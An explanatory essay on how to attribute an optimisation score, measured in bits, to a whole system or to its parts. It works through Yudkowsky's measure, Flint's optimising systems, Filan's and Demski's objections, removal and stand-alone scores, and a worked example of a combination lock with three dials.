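# Attributing optimisation to a system and its parts

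## What an optimisation score measures and where the boundary enters

In research on intelligent agents, optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. Natural selection, chess programs and engineers all do this. An optimisation score measures, usually in bits, how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have been by default.

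Optimisers rarely occur alone, so it is hard to say which one a score belongs to. A company consists of people who each pursue results, and it operates in an economy with other companies. A neural network contains smaller networks that do part of its work. When a company achieves a very improbable result, one can try to score the company, a department or a single engineer, but the company's score does not determine the other two. Several rules exist for assigning those scores, and they give different results.

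### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed the usual score in two blog posts of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Besides the outcome itself, the calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes and allows ties. The other is a measure on the space of outcomes, which gives each outcome its weight. The steps are these:

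1. Take the outcome x that occurred.
2. Collect x together with every outcome that ranks as high or higher.
3. Add up the default probability of everything in that collection.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the sum and reverse its sign.

As a formula:

score(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely by default. The best scores 3 bits, because chance would match it one time in eight. The second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. The worst scores 0, because all eight are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky equates 20 bits with a probability of one in a million. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, quotes the more exact figure of 19.9 bits from the wiki of the LessWrong forum.

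The default is the probability distribution over outcomes if the thing being scored were absent, random or inactive. In the simplest version of the measure, Yudkowsky counts the possible outcomes, which treats them all as equally likely. He adds that the count stands in for the "unoptimized probabilities", so the score measures how surprising such a good result would be to an observer if no optimisation process were present. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes the default explicitly in its formula, as a distribution over what happens if the agent does not act or takes some standard action. The choice of default can change the score a lot. If the second-best of the eight outcomes happened nine times in ten by default, reaching it would score at most 0.15 bits, instead of the 2 bits it scores when all eight are equally likely.

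Later proposals keep the comparison with a default. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) starts from a passive distribution over the paths a system might follow and defines a set of paths that are valid and have a small passive probability. It credits a system only with the probability it moves into that set. A yes-or-no test of whether a path belongs to the set replaces Yudkowsky's full ranking. What counts as valid depends on the domain. For an organism it might be staying viable, and for a piece of text it might be making sense.

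The score does not depend on effort. One of the replies to Armstrong's question compares two tasks: finding the number that gives z when added to x, and finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula come out as required. Subtraction solves the first, but nobody knows a fast general method for the second. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed in both, their solutions still score the same. Yudkowsky accepts this. He uses "optimisation power" for the ability to shape the world and "intelligence" for doing so efficiently, and he suggests measuring intelligence by dividing the score by the resources used. A rule of attribution therefore has to divide up a result, and a part gets no share merely for using time or computing power.

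### Actions with uncertain results

An action seldom guarantees one outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it may lead to, each weighted by its probability under that action:

expected score(a) = Σ P(x given a) × score(x)

Suppose an action yields the best of the same eight outcomes half the time and the fourth best otherwise. Those outcomes score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the action scores their average, 2 bits. It ties with an action that always yields the second-best outcome. They would tie even if the best outcome were a thousand times better than all the others, because the score depends only on how the outcomes are ranked.

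Yudkowsky recognised that plans with uncertain results call for a utility function, which represents how much better one outcome is than another. Optimisation can then be measured by the share of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries instead to build utilities into the score of each outcome, but adding one terrible outcome that never happens to the list can then make the score arbitrarily low. The search for a better formula is also limited by an impossibility result from later in 2023, which shows that little other than expected utility itself meets a short list of natural requirements.

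The averaging also gives chance a positive score. If one of the eight outcomes comes up at random, the expected score is 1.09 bits, even with no optimiser. Finding what a process contributed therefore requires subtracting the score expected from chance. The net score does this by taking the expected score when a set of parts acts and subtracting the expected score when every part is at its default.

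### Where the boundary enters

The formula has terms for an outcome, an ordering and a default, but none for an optimiser. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits whether one person, forty people, or one person with a very good machine brought it about.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects to this. In the commenter's example, one of two adjacent buttons brings about the world you would like best, and the other gets you a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, yet the scores are vastly different. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so much of what looks like a person's optimisation power may lie in the surroundings. The commenter grants that a default that accounts for location would help, since tacos are rarer in deserts, but argues that finding the right default is then "the entire problem".

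A large part of that problem is deciding what the default removes. A boundary is a choice of which variables count as inside the thing being scored. To work out what would have happened without that thing, one has to settle what else goes with it. In Yudkowsky's wording, the default removes every optimisation process at once, which suits a score for everything together. To score a part, the default has to remove that part and leave the rest, which raises further difficulties.

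The first comments on *Optimization* raised the question of where to draw the system's boundary. One reader wrote that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, he might manage to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he would get only as far as a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. His abilities are the same in both places. If the default removes him but leaves the workshop, his score covers the step from a heap of parts to a vehicle. If it also removes industrial society, the score is far higher, but it belongs to him and that society together. Another commenter imagines two identical computers locked underground on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get itself out, and asks how much of the universe has to count as part of the process before its power has a unique value.

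Yudkowsky replied to the vehicle builder that this was one reason he speaks of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers. He wrote that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of people, although a good deal of extra effort goes in at the end. The score can then be attributed to a process defined as widely as necessary, but this leaves open how much of the score belongs to the crew.

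One can also stipulate the boundary. In the discussion under Armstrong's question, one reply assigns the score to a particular system, meaning the agent with its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The two computers on the moon are then different systems and may have different scores, which seems right. But with people, it is easy to draw the boundary in the wrong place. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports an objection to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. His questioner said this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. That ranking follows only if we credit a leader with everything their government gets done.

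People sometimes move the boundary without noticing. Yudkowsky points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would find very hard. They include their own intelligence in the default, so an obvious solution is not improbable. He makes a related point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Building the machine was a one-time effort for the programmers, who could then win games by pressing a button, but the machine still had to optimise every game. He concludes that we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers, perhaps together with the economy that built the hardware, with something like natural selection. This comparison separates the two levels but does not divide a win between them. Deep Blue would not exist without the programmers,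 so a default that excludes them also excludes its wins.

Three cases show how differently boundaries can run.

- **Agent and environment.** Some models draw the line in advance. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, the agent sends out an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, and the two have no other contact. A real robot has no such clean edge: its battery, or a map that it keeps on a distant server, could go on either side.
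- **Company and employees.** A firm acts only through its staff, but much of what the staff achieve depends on the firm's equipment, its name and one another.
- **Model and subnetworks.** A trained neural network is a large web of adjustable numbers, in which researchers pick out groups of units that seem to do a particular job. One unit may belong to several groups.

Optimisers are nested when one is inside the other, as an employee is in a firm. They overlap when they share some parts but neither contains the other, as when two project teams share an engineer or two subnetworks share some units. Once we draw a boundary between an agent and its environment, they share no parts, but the agent's results still depend on the environment.

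### A lock with three dials

A combination lock is a small example that has all of these relations. It has three dials with eight positions each, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, and one of them opens it. The two outcomes are open and closed, and open is better. By default, each dial is at a random position, independently of the others.

A random attempt opens the lock with probability 1/512, so opening it scores −log₂(1/512) = 9 bits. Every outcome is at least as good as the lock staying closed, so staying closed scores −log₂(1) = 0 bits.

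With one of the two outcomes worth nothing, the expected score is 9 bits times the probability of opening. Now let k of the dials stand at the right position and leave the other 3 − k random. Each random dial is right one time in eight, and the lock opens only if all of them are. This gives

expected score = 9 × (1/8)^(3 − k)

| Dials set correctly | Probability of opening | Expected score (bits) |
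|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/512 | 9/512 ≈ 0.018 |
| 1 | 1/64 | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 9/8 = 1.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |

With only two outcomes, any utility function that prefers "open" ranks actions by their chance of opening the lock. The expected score ranks them the same way, so the problem with averaging over an ordering does not arise here.

All four rows use the same scale. Opening is worth 9 bits because setting all three dials at random succeeds once in 512 tries, and it keeps that value whoever turns which dial. The rows differ only in how many dials are at their default, which depends on where the boundary is drawn. If one person sets all three dials, removing that person returns all three to their random default, and the expected score falls from 9 bits to 0.018. Removing one of three people who each set one dial returns only that dial to random, and the expected score falls to 1.125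 bits.

The three dials together have a net score of 9 − 0.018 = 8.98 bits. The 0.018 bits are subtracted to account for luck, since a lock that nobody has touched might happen to be open.

Suppose someone who knows the combination turns the first two dials while a friend turns the third. The first dial is nested in the pair that this person controls, and that pair shares the second dial with the pair formed by the second and third. The three dials are identical, but each further correct dial multiplies the expected score by eight, so setting one correctly adds very little when the others are random and a great deal when they are right. How much of the 8.98 bits belongs to one dial, and how much to the two dials that one person turns?

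## The view that only the whole system has a score

One answer is that only a whole system optimises, so the 8.98 bits belong to the lock and the people together, and no dial or person has a share. Alex Flint (2020), an AI safety researcher, makes the fullest case for this view in *The ground of optimization*. He wants a physical definition of optimisation that covers a computer program, a team of builders and a tree, and does not try to score anything in bits. His definition does not mention an optimiser.

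### Optimising systems

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set into a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. He calls the large set the basin of attraction. The system has to be physically closed, so it includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1, measures the slope of the function (x² − 2)² at that guess, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps will bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or print a wrong answer if changed this way. Builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint are another optimising system. If an intruder takes out some walls at night, the builders put them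 back the next day. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not qualify, because moving one changes where the balls come to rest.

Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how improbable a result was, while Flint asks whether the system would have reached the same result from a different starting point. The two approaches give different answers for a bottle of water with its cap on. The water stays in a small region, which would be very improbable if the molecules could go anywhere, so the cap seems to be an optimiser under a measure based on improbability. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had raised this as an objection to such definitions. Flint does not count the capped bottle as an optimising system, because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

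Flint had forerunners in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and in robotics. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards equilibria that resist change. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a web page about his work, quotes this claim and objects that it is too strong, because some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle. In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) models an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that are "jointly responsible" for what the agent does. In a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, he says that the proper unit for studying behaviour is the brain, body and environment together.

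Flint adds three measures of an optimising system to this tradition. Robustness is the number of ways one can disturb the system without stopping it from reaching its target, and how large the disturbances can be. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone changes critical bits in its computer's memory. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while it goes on optimising. Changing a few memory cells can send a robot to a different destination, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. Duality is the extent to which one can separate the engine that does the optimising from the object being optimised. Duality matters most for attribution, because a system without a separable engine has no obvious part to credit with the optimising.

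### Looking for the engine

A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot is a highly dualistic system. If someone shifts the vase, the robot can go and get it, but many small changes to the robot itself would leave it inert. We can use this difference in fragility to identify the robot as the engine and the vase as the object.

The same search for the part that does the optimising fails with a tree. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and Flint points out that it will put up a new trunk even after someone cuts it down at the base. He considers natural selection, which produced the tree but is not present in the plot of ground where it grows. DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters. A strand of DNA also does nothing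 without a cell to build proteins from it and a whole tree to collect water and energy. Flint concludes that a tree does not divide into an engine and an object.

Fragility is a useful clue to which part of a system is the engine, but it can mislead. A commenter on the essay imagines an AI that keeps working when one of its servers fails or some of its data becomes corrupt. This AI isn't fragile, but it still looks like the engine, with the rest of the world as its object. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI. He thinks present-day AI systems are quite dualistic mainly because they run on computers that their surroundings rarely disturb.

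Even where a system has an engine, Flint does not expect to be able to divide the engine further. Filan had asked whether a man's liver optimises his income, since without a liver he would earn nothing. Flint replies that the man and the economy together form an optimising system and that the liver is necessary to it, but that the question of whether the liver does the optimising need not have an answer. He compares it to asking which of a planet and its star is "doing the orbiting", or whether a car's fuel pump is its true source of motion. He recommends that we "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the overall system. Filan responds in the comments that a liver clearly is an optimiser, because it reliably keeps conditions in the body stable. He had meant only to deny that it optimises income. They therefore disagree partly about whether a part can have a target of its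 own.

*Optimizer*, a page on the wiki of the agent-theory research group Dovetail, takes a milder position. It says that, under most definitions of optimisation, a system can undergo optimisation without any particular thing doing the optimising. The page still allows that some systems have an optimiser, which one may be able to locate by changing one region and seeing whether the optimisation stops. Its companion page, *Defining optimization*, notes that the field has no accepted formal definition yet. It accepts that very simple systems with an attractor (a set of states they settle into) count as optimising, and says that the more interesting optimisers are agents.

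### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

A ball in a valley is one of the simplest optimising systems. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom doesn't change the starting positions or the target, but it lets the system overcome more obstacles. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball moved only by gravity gets stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over.

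Flint says that the system with the robot is more robust, and so optimises more strongly. He does not say how much of the optimisation is due to the robot. On an open slope the ball would have reached the bottom anyway, and on a blocked slope it needs the robot to get it past the barrier and the slope to take it the rest of the way. The robot also makes the system more fragile in some respects. Cutting a wire could disable the robot, and changing a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

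Whether the system has become more robust overall therefore depends on how one compares a barrier across a valley with a single altered bit. One commenter argues that this comparison already requires knowing which parts do the optimising. Switching off a powerful AI is a tiny physical change with an enormous effect, and the commenter thinks we cannot sensibly measure the size of such a disturbance until we know that the switch controls the optimiser. If so, Flint needs some notion of an engine to measure the whole system. He could instead list the disturbances a system survives without combining them into one number, but then he could not always say which of two systems optimises more.

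### The lock as an optimising system

Flint suggests in the comments that one could measure the degree of optimisation by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin. If three people each look after one dial of the combination lock and turn it to the right position whenever it is off, the lock will go from any of the 512 combinations to the one that opens it. The ratio of basin to target is then 512 to 1, or 9 bits, the same as the score for opening the lock.

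If one person leaves, their dial stays where it was, and the lock opens from only 64 of the 512 starting combinations, the ones in which that dial was already right. With one person left it opens from 8, and with nobody it opens from 1, the combination that was already correct. In powers of two, these numbers are 2⁹, 2⁶, 2³ and 2⁰, so each departure removes 3 bits, which looks like a fair share for each person.

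Dividing the score works only because exactly one person looks after each dial. Suppose instead that two people can each set all three dials. If either one leaves, the lock still opens from all 512 combinations, so that person seems to have contributed nothing, but if both leave, all 9 bits disappear. The whole system can therefore have a definite score when its parts do not, and in cases like this Flint's refusal to divide the score looks reasonable.

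The score for the whole system also depends on how one describes it. Another commenter observes that adding irrelevant variables, which the system always resets to zero, can make the basin as large as one likes. If the lock had a fourth dial that only sprang back to zero, there would be 4,096 starting states for the same single target, and the system would gain 3 bits without doing anything more useful. Someone who scores only the whole must still choose which variables to count, and so must still ask whether some boundaries are better than others.

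### What the refusal leaves out

Scoring only the group does prevent double counting, because no individual can claim the result. The lock would probably have stayed shut if any one of the three people had been missing, and if each claimed the result for that reason, one opened lock would count as three achievements.

This protection holds only while we consider a single whole system. The sealed chamber with the builders is an optimising system whose target is a finished house. One builder with a pile of bricks may also be an optimising system, whose target is a finished wall, and so may that builder's liver with the blood it regulates. The definition applies to each separately and gives no rule for relating the wall's score to the house's. Adding the two scores would count the wall twice.

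Some biologists want to compare a whole with its parts. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, measures agency by how well a system solves problems, and argues that a whole's agency can exceed the sum of its parts' agency. That claim makes sense only if the parts have scores that can be added.

People who manage parts also need something of the kind. A mechanic needs to know how a car would run without its fuel pump, or with a better one, but not whether the pump is the true source of the car's motion. Flint accepts that a part may be necessary, which is enough to explain why a car with a broken pump will not start. But it does not help an owner who can afford one new part choose the one that will improve the car most. Nor does it help someone decide how much to pay each of the two people at the lock from the previous section.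 One turns two dials and the other turns one, but both people and the lock itself are necessary.

### Adding an object to an environment

A comment under the essay proposes a way to assess individual objects. In this proposal, a task is an environment together with a set of target states. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the environment into an optimising system for that target. How well the object performs depends on how quickly the system reaches the target and how much disturbance the system can withstand. The more tasks an object can solve, and the more varied they are, the more general its intelligence. Flint liked this idea of generality but added that the object has to get the target from somewhere. A robot that can put a vase in many places needs the coordinates of the intended place in its memory, so strictly speaking one adds a slightly different object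 for each task.

The proposal gives a part something like a score while keeping Flint's definition for the whole. It also brings back the default, because to say that an object turned an environment into an optimising system, one must know what the environment would have done without the object. Flint's definition does not need this comparison, since it depends only on how a single system behaves from different starting states.

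Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case where the comparison can go wrong. Filan is playing Go and choosing his moves well. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or dies. Without Filan, his side would be more likely to win. The environment already contained a system that wins, so adding Filan does not create one, yet he is plainly trying to win and is good at it. Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the case correctly, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker. Strictly, however, that definition applies to the whole arrangement of players and board, and Filan counts as the optimiser under it only if one first picks him out as the engine.

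The comment that proposed the repair also mentions a difficulty with it. An accounting program passes the test for keeping correct accounts, because adding it to an office with a competent accountant gives a system that reliably gets the accounts right. As a possible fix, the comment suggests also requiring the system to withstand any change in what the people in the environment do.

The two versions of the test give opposite results for the lock with three people. When the other two are already at work, adding the third person makes the lock open from every starting combination, so the third person passes. The first and second pass for the same reason, and each gets full credit for the same opened lock. If the system must also withstand any change in what the other two do, nobody passes, because one person cannot reliably open the lock while the others leave their dials in the wrong positions.

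## The view that a part's score is the difference it makes

One way to find out what a fuel pump does for a car is to remove it and try to start the engine. In the same way, any part of a system deserves credit for what would be lost without it. An experiment can measure how far the score falls when one part goes back to its default and the rest keep running, whether or not any one part is really doing the optimising.

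This rule has several strengths. It applies equally to a person, a gene and a group of units in a neural network, and it needs no theory of what an agent is. The whole system's net score is already a difference of this kind. The rule also fits an old account of causes, which Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* traces back to David Hume, in which, roughly, A causes B if B would not have happened without A. It is also useful in practice, because an owner deciding how much to spend on protecting one part from failure needs to know how much worse the system would do if that part failed.

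### Two differences on one lock

"Without the part" can mean two things, because the other parts may or may not be acting at the time. The removal score of a part is the fall in the whole's score when that part goes back to its default and the others keep acting. Its stand-alone score is the rise in score when it acts and all the others are at their defaults. Let E be the expected score when the parts in brackets act and every other part is at its default. Then

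removal score = E(all the parts) − E(all the other parts)

stand-alone score = E(this part) − E(no parts)

The lock's expected scores with three, two, one and no dials set correctly (9, 1.125, 0.141 and 0.018 bits) give these results:

| Part | Removal score (bits) | Stand-alone score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 9 − 1.125 = 7.875 | 0.141 − 0.018 = 0.123 |
| Two dials, taken as one part | 9 − 0.141 = 8.859 | 1.125 − 0.018 = 1.107 |
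| All three dials | 9 − 0.018 = 8.98 | 9 − 0.018 = 8.98 |

The removal scores of the three dials sum to 23.6 bits, more than two and a half times the whole lock's score. Their stand-alone scores sum to 0.37 bits, about 4% of the lock's score.

To see why, suppose someone sets the dials one after another. The first correct dial raises the expected score by 0.123 bits, the second by 0.984 and the third by 7.875, and these do add up to 8.98. A dial's removal score is what it would add if it were set last, and its stand-alone score is what it would add if it were set first.

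The choice between removal and stand-alone scores affects how two people at the lock would split a reward in proportion to their scores. One person turns two dials and a friend turns the third. By removal, the person with two dials scores 8.859 bits and the friend scores 7.875, so that person gets only an eighth more than the friend. By stand-alone scores, that person gets nine times as much. If they had counted dials, they would probably have agreed on a two-to-one split, which neither method gives.

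One person's removal score and the other's stand-alone score always sum to the net score. Here 8.859 + 0.123 and 7.875 + 1.107 both come to 8.98. The two people could therefore divide the whole result exactly by giving one of them the removal score and the other the stand-alone score. They would have to choose who counts as having acted last, and so gets the removal score, unless they averaged over both orders, as the Shapley value does.

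### Two thermostats

Now take a room with two thermostats, each of which can keep it at the right temperature alone. Suppose the pair's net score, after subtracting what chance would achieve, is 3 bits. If either thermostat fails, the other still keeps the room at the right temperature, so each has a removal score of 0. Each also produces the whole result when the other is switched off, so each has a stand-alone score of 3. The removal scores sum to 0 and the stand-alone scores to 6, so neither sum equals the net score.

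This reverses the pattern on the lock. The dials show synergy, meaning that they produce a result only together, so each contributes more when the others are working. Either thermostat would produce the result alone, so each contributes less when the other is working, which is called redundancy. Removal scores therefore count a joint result several times and can miss a duplicated one altogether, while stand-alone scores can miss a joint result and count a duplicated one several times.

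The two scores agree when the task is separable, which means that what each part adds does not depend on what the others do. If each dial locked its own box, and we scored the boxes separately and added the results, each dial would score 3 − 3/8 = 2.625 bits by either method. The three scores would sum to the net score for the boxes.

Many groups combine synergy and redundancy, and the two methods can then rank the members in opposite orders. Suppose Ann and Ben can each set the first two dials of the lock, and only Carl can set the third. Ann and Ben can replace each other, so each has a removal score of 0, while Carl's is 7.875 bits. Acting alone, Ann or Ben would add 1.107 bits and Carl only 0.123. An employer should therefore keep Carl if someone has to be dismissed, but choose Ann or Ben if only one person can be hired.

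### When someone else would have done it

A removal score of zero seems wrong for a thermostat that has kept the room warm all winter. Chockler and Halpern use an election to address this problem. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, but if the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could, so by the simple test nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would have to change before a given voter could change the result. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Each supporter has a responsibility of 1 in the 6–5 election, where k is 0, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, where k is 5. In a 1001–0 election, each voter would have a responsibility of 1/501.

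*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), a later survey of this work, reports that the measure captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. The measure also gives a sensible answer for the thermostats. One of them has to fail before the other becomes critical, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Multiplying that by the 3 bits at stake gives each thermostat 1.5 bits, and the two shares add up to the full 3 bits.

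However, the shares add up to 1 only by coincidence. The responsibilities of the eleven voters, at 1/6 each, add up to 11/6, those of the six supporters in the close election add up to 6, and each dial on the lock has a responsibility of 1. The measure shows how close a part came to being critical, so redundant parts still get a score, but it was not designed to divide a result among the parts.

A removal score can also be negative, as it is for Filan in his Go example, because a stronger player would replace him. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* is modelled on a philosophical thought experiment in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, not knowing that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. The point is that she is responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. Similarly, Filan is optimising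 even though the game would have gone better without him.

We could test Filan with the backup player switched off, just as we test one vote after changing five others. Or we could use his beliefs to calculate the difference he makes, since he does not know about the backup player. Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame works in this second way. A person's degree of blame is the responsibility we would expect them to have, given a particular state of knowledge. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows who, the marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

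Switching to beliefs means choosing whose beliefs to use. A reply to Filan gives the example of a woman who has lived all her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Her removal score for the number of paintings is negative if we use what really happens, but large and positive if we use her beliefs. The reply offers two options: apply the same prior beliefs to every agent, which will make those with different beliefs look foolish, or try to extract each agent's own beliefs, which nobody yet knows how to do in general.

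### The bottle cap and the liver

The problems so far concern how much credit a part gets, but Filan's best-known examples suggest that making a difference may be the wrong kind of thing to credit. He objects to any definition that counts a system as optimising for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. The cap on the water bottle is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, but it passes this test because loosening it or making a hole in it would let the water evaporate or spill.

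Filan did not find this example entirely convincing, because Yudkowsky could answer that a cap is most simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape, so nobody needs to regard it as an optimiser. The liver, on which Filan's income also depends, is too complicated to dismiss in this way. As long as the rest of his body works as it does, he can hardly think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. By the standard of making a difference, then, the liver does nearly as well as possible at raising his income. Filan would rather say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and produces the chemicals that digestion needs.

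The same problem arises with the lock. Suppose a drop of glue happens to hold the third dial in the right position. If we remove the glue and the dial goes back to a random position, the expected score falls by 7.875 bits, exactly as it does when we remove a person who worked out where the dial should be. Valuing the glue and the person equally is right if we want to know what to protect, but it would badly mislead us about where the intelligence is.

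*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the bottle cap to separate these two questions. According to the paper, a person optimised the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water, but the cap itself optimises nothing because it runs no optimisation algorithm. Filan would also like a definition that takes internal algorithms into account. But looking at internal algorithms does not move the score from the cap to its designer. If there would have been no cap without the designer, removing either one loses the same water, so each link in this chain of causes has the full removal score, as each dial on a lock does.

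One reply to Filan keeps the test but draws a different conclusion from it. If a goal does much better because a thing exists, the thing need not be an optimiser, but it probably resulted from one. The bottle cap has a designer and the liver evolved by natural selection, so both examples seem to fit. Filan answers that this inference also leads to false conclusions. There would be no Holiday Inns without the earth's crust, but the crust is not the work of something trying to maximise the number of Holiday Inns. His liver is not the work of something trying to maximise his income, either.

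The person who made this reply then added the condition that the thing must be causally downstream from the optimiser. This excludes the crust, which existed long before anybody built a hotel. It probably excludes the liver too, unless Filan looks after his liver for the sake of his career. But the size of the difference is then no longer enough. We also have to know where the optimiser is and what it is aiming at, which the test was supposed to help us find out.

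Other replies propose different extra conditions:

- An optimiser must be able to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and have a link between the two that tends to improve the result. A cap senses nothing and has only one thing it can do. A liver senses the blood, but it has no access to a bank balance.
- The liver affects income only by way of health, so its target is health. This requires some rule for deciding where along a chain of effects to stop.
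- An optimiser must succeed in many environments, including hostile ones. The example is a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which humans could not get off the bottle whatever they tried. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances.

The last condition is the most similar to the original test, since it repeats the same comparison in many settings. But another commenter asks how to count and weight the circumstances, and points out that it is easy to think of tasks at which a boulder outperforms a person. Staying in place during a storm is one example. The choice of environments can therefore still determine which of the two scores higher.

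### Forgetting the agent

To remove a part, we also have to say what the world would be like without it. Abram Demski, in *Meaning and Agency*, argues that this already depends on knowing where the agent is. He uses Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure how well the friend is optimising, we might compare the journey with one where the friend turns at random at every junction.

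Demski observes that Yudkowsky's beliefs do not directly supply this comparison. If we sampled journeys from those beliefs, the turns would look random, but every journey would end at the airport in good time, because Yudkowsky believes that his friend is competent. Arriving would then be unsurprising and would score almost nothing. To get a useful default, Yudkowsky has to ignore his friend's competence but keep what he believes about the streets, the traffic and the car. Demski suspects that any algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector" to pick out the agent first. If so, we could use the score only to confirm that something we had already picked out is an agent.

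A commenter on the essay replies that people forget in this selective way all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, for example, you imagine a typical person in the same situation and compare. Demski agrees that this often works but doubts that it has a satisfying mathematical version, especially one that does not rely on an agent detector.

The commenter also suggests comparing what happened with the average over every possible trajectory of the system. The average includes the optimiser, but it also includes so many other trajectories that the optimiser hardly affects it, so we don't have to delete anything. For the whole lock, this gives a default without requiring us to draw a boundary. Averaging over all 512 combinations gives 0.018 bits, the default we have been using. But to score the third dial, we must average over its eight positions while holding the first two dials still,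 which requires us to have already marked off the third dial as a part.

This objection is weaker when the part's boundary is already known. A manager who wonders what would happen if one employee left can find that employee on the payroll, without an agency detector. The manager must still decide what leaves with the employee. If the employee wrote a manual that everyone else uses, the loss is much smaller when the manual stays. The objection is much more serious for a neural network, where finding the parts that pursue a goal may be the purpose of the measurement.

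Demski proposes a test that does not require removing anything. Alice regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, after learning what Bob chose and using only her honest beliefs, she would choose the same thing to pursue that goal. He calls this endorsement. It gives a yes or a no instead of a number of bits, but he suggests it could also rank agents. Carol ranks above Bob if Alice would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after learning Carol's.

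A commenter's counterexample shows that this ranking is not transitive, although Demski expected that whoever ranks above Carol would also rank above Bob. Alice wants to guess how a coin landed. Yolanda and Zoe have both seen it; Yolanda gives the right answer three times in four, and Zoe 99 times in 100. Xavier reports only whether Zoe is wrong, saying 1 if she is and 0 if she is not. (The original uses letters instead of names.) Alice prefers Yolanda's answer to Xavier's, because Xavier's alone gives her no information about the coin, and she prefers Zoe's answer to Yolanda's. But she will not always follow Zoe over Xavier, because when Xavier says 1 she knows that Zoe is wrong. With both their answers, she can always work out how the coin landed. Synergy is therefore a problem even for a test that removes nobody.

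### A reference agent

We can also avoid having to forget the agent by deciding in advance what will replace it. We split the world into an agent and an environment, put a reference agent in the real agent's place, and measure how much better or worse the real agent does. The reference agent might do nothing and let the environment run its course. In the car example, we can compare the friend with another driver instead of imagining the friend without their competence.

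This makes the comparison definite, and one could run it in a simulation. However, it assumes the initial split, so it answers Demski only when we already know which part to replace. We must also choose the reference agent, and the score depends heavily on that choice. The removal score of 7.875 bits for a person at the third dial assumes a replacement who leaves the dial at a random position. If the replacement gets the dial right half the time, the expected score without the original person is 4.5 bits, so that person makes a difference of 4.5 bits. The difference is 0 if the replacement knows the combination, and the full 9 bits if the replacement always sets the dial wrongly.

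Doing nothing is no more neutral a reference than the alternatives. A driver who does nothing will soon crash, so almost anyone looks like a powerful optimiser by comparison. A driver who turns at random gets lost, and a typical local driver arrives on time or perhaps ten minutes late. For some purposes, one reference is plainly right. An employer, for example, should compare an employee with their probable replacement. But the employee's score then depends partly on the labour market.

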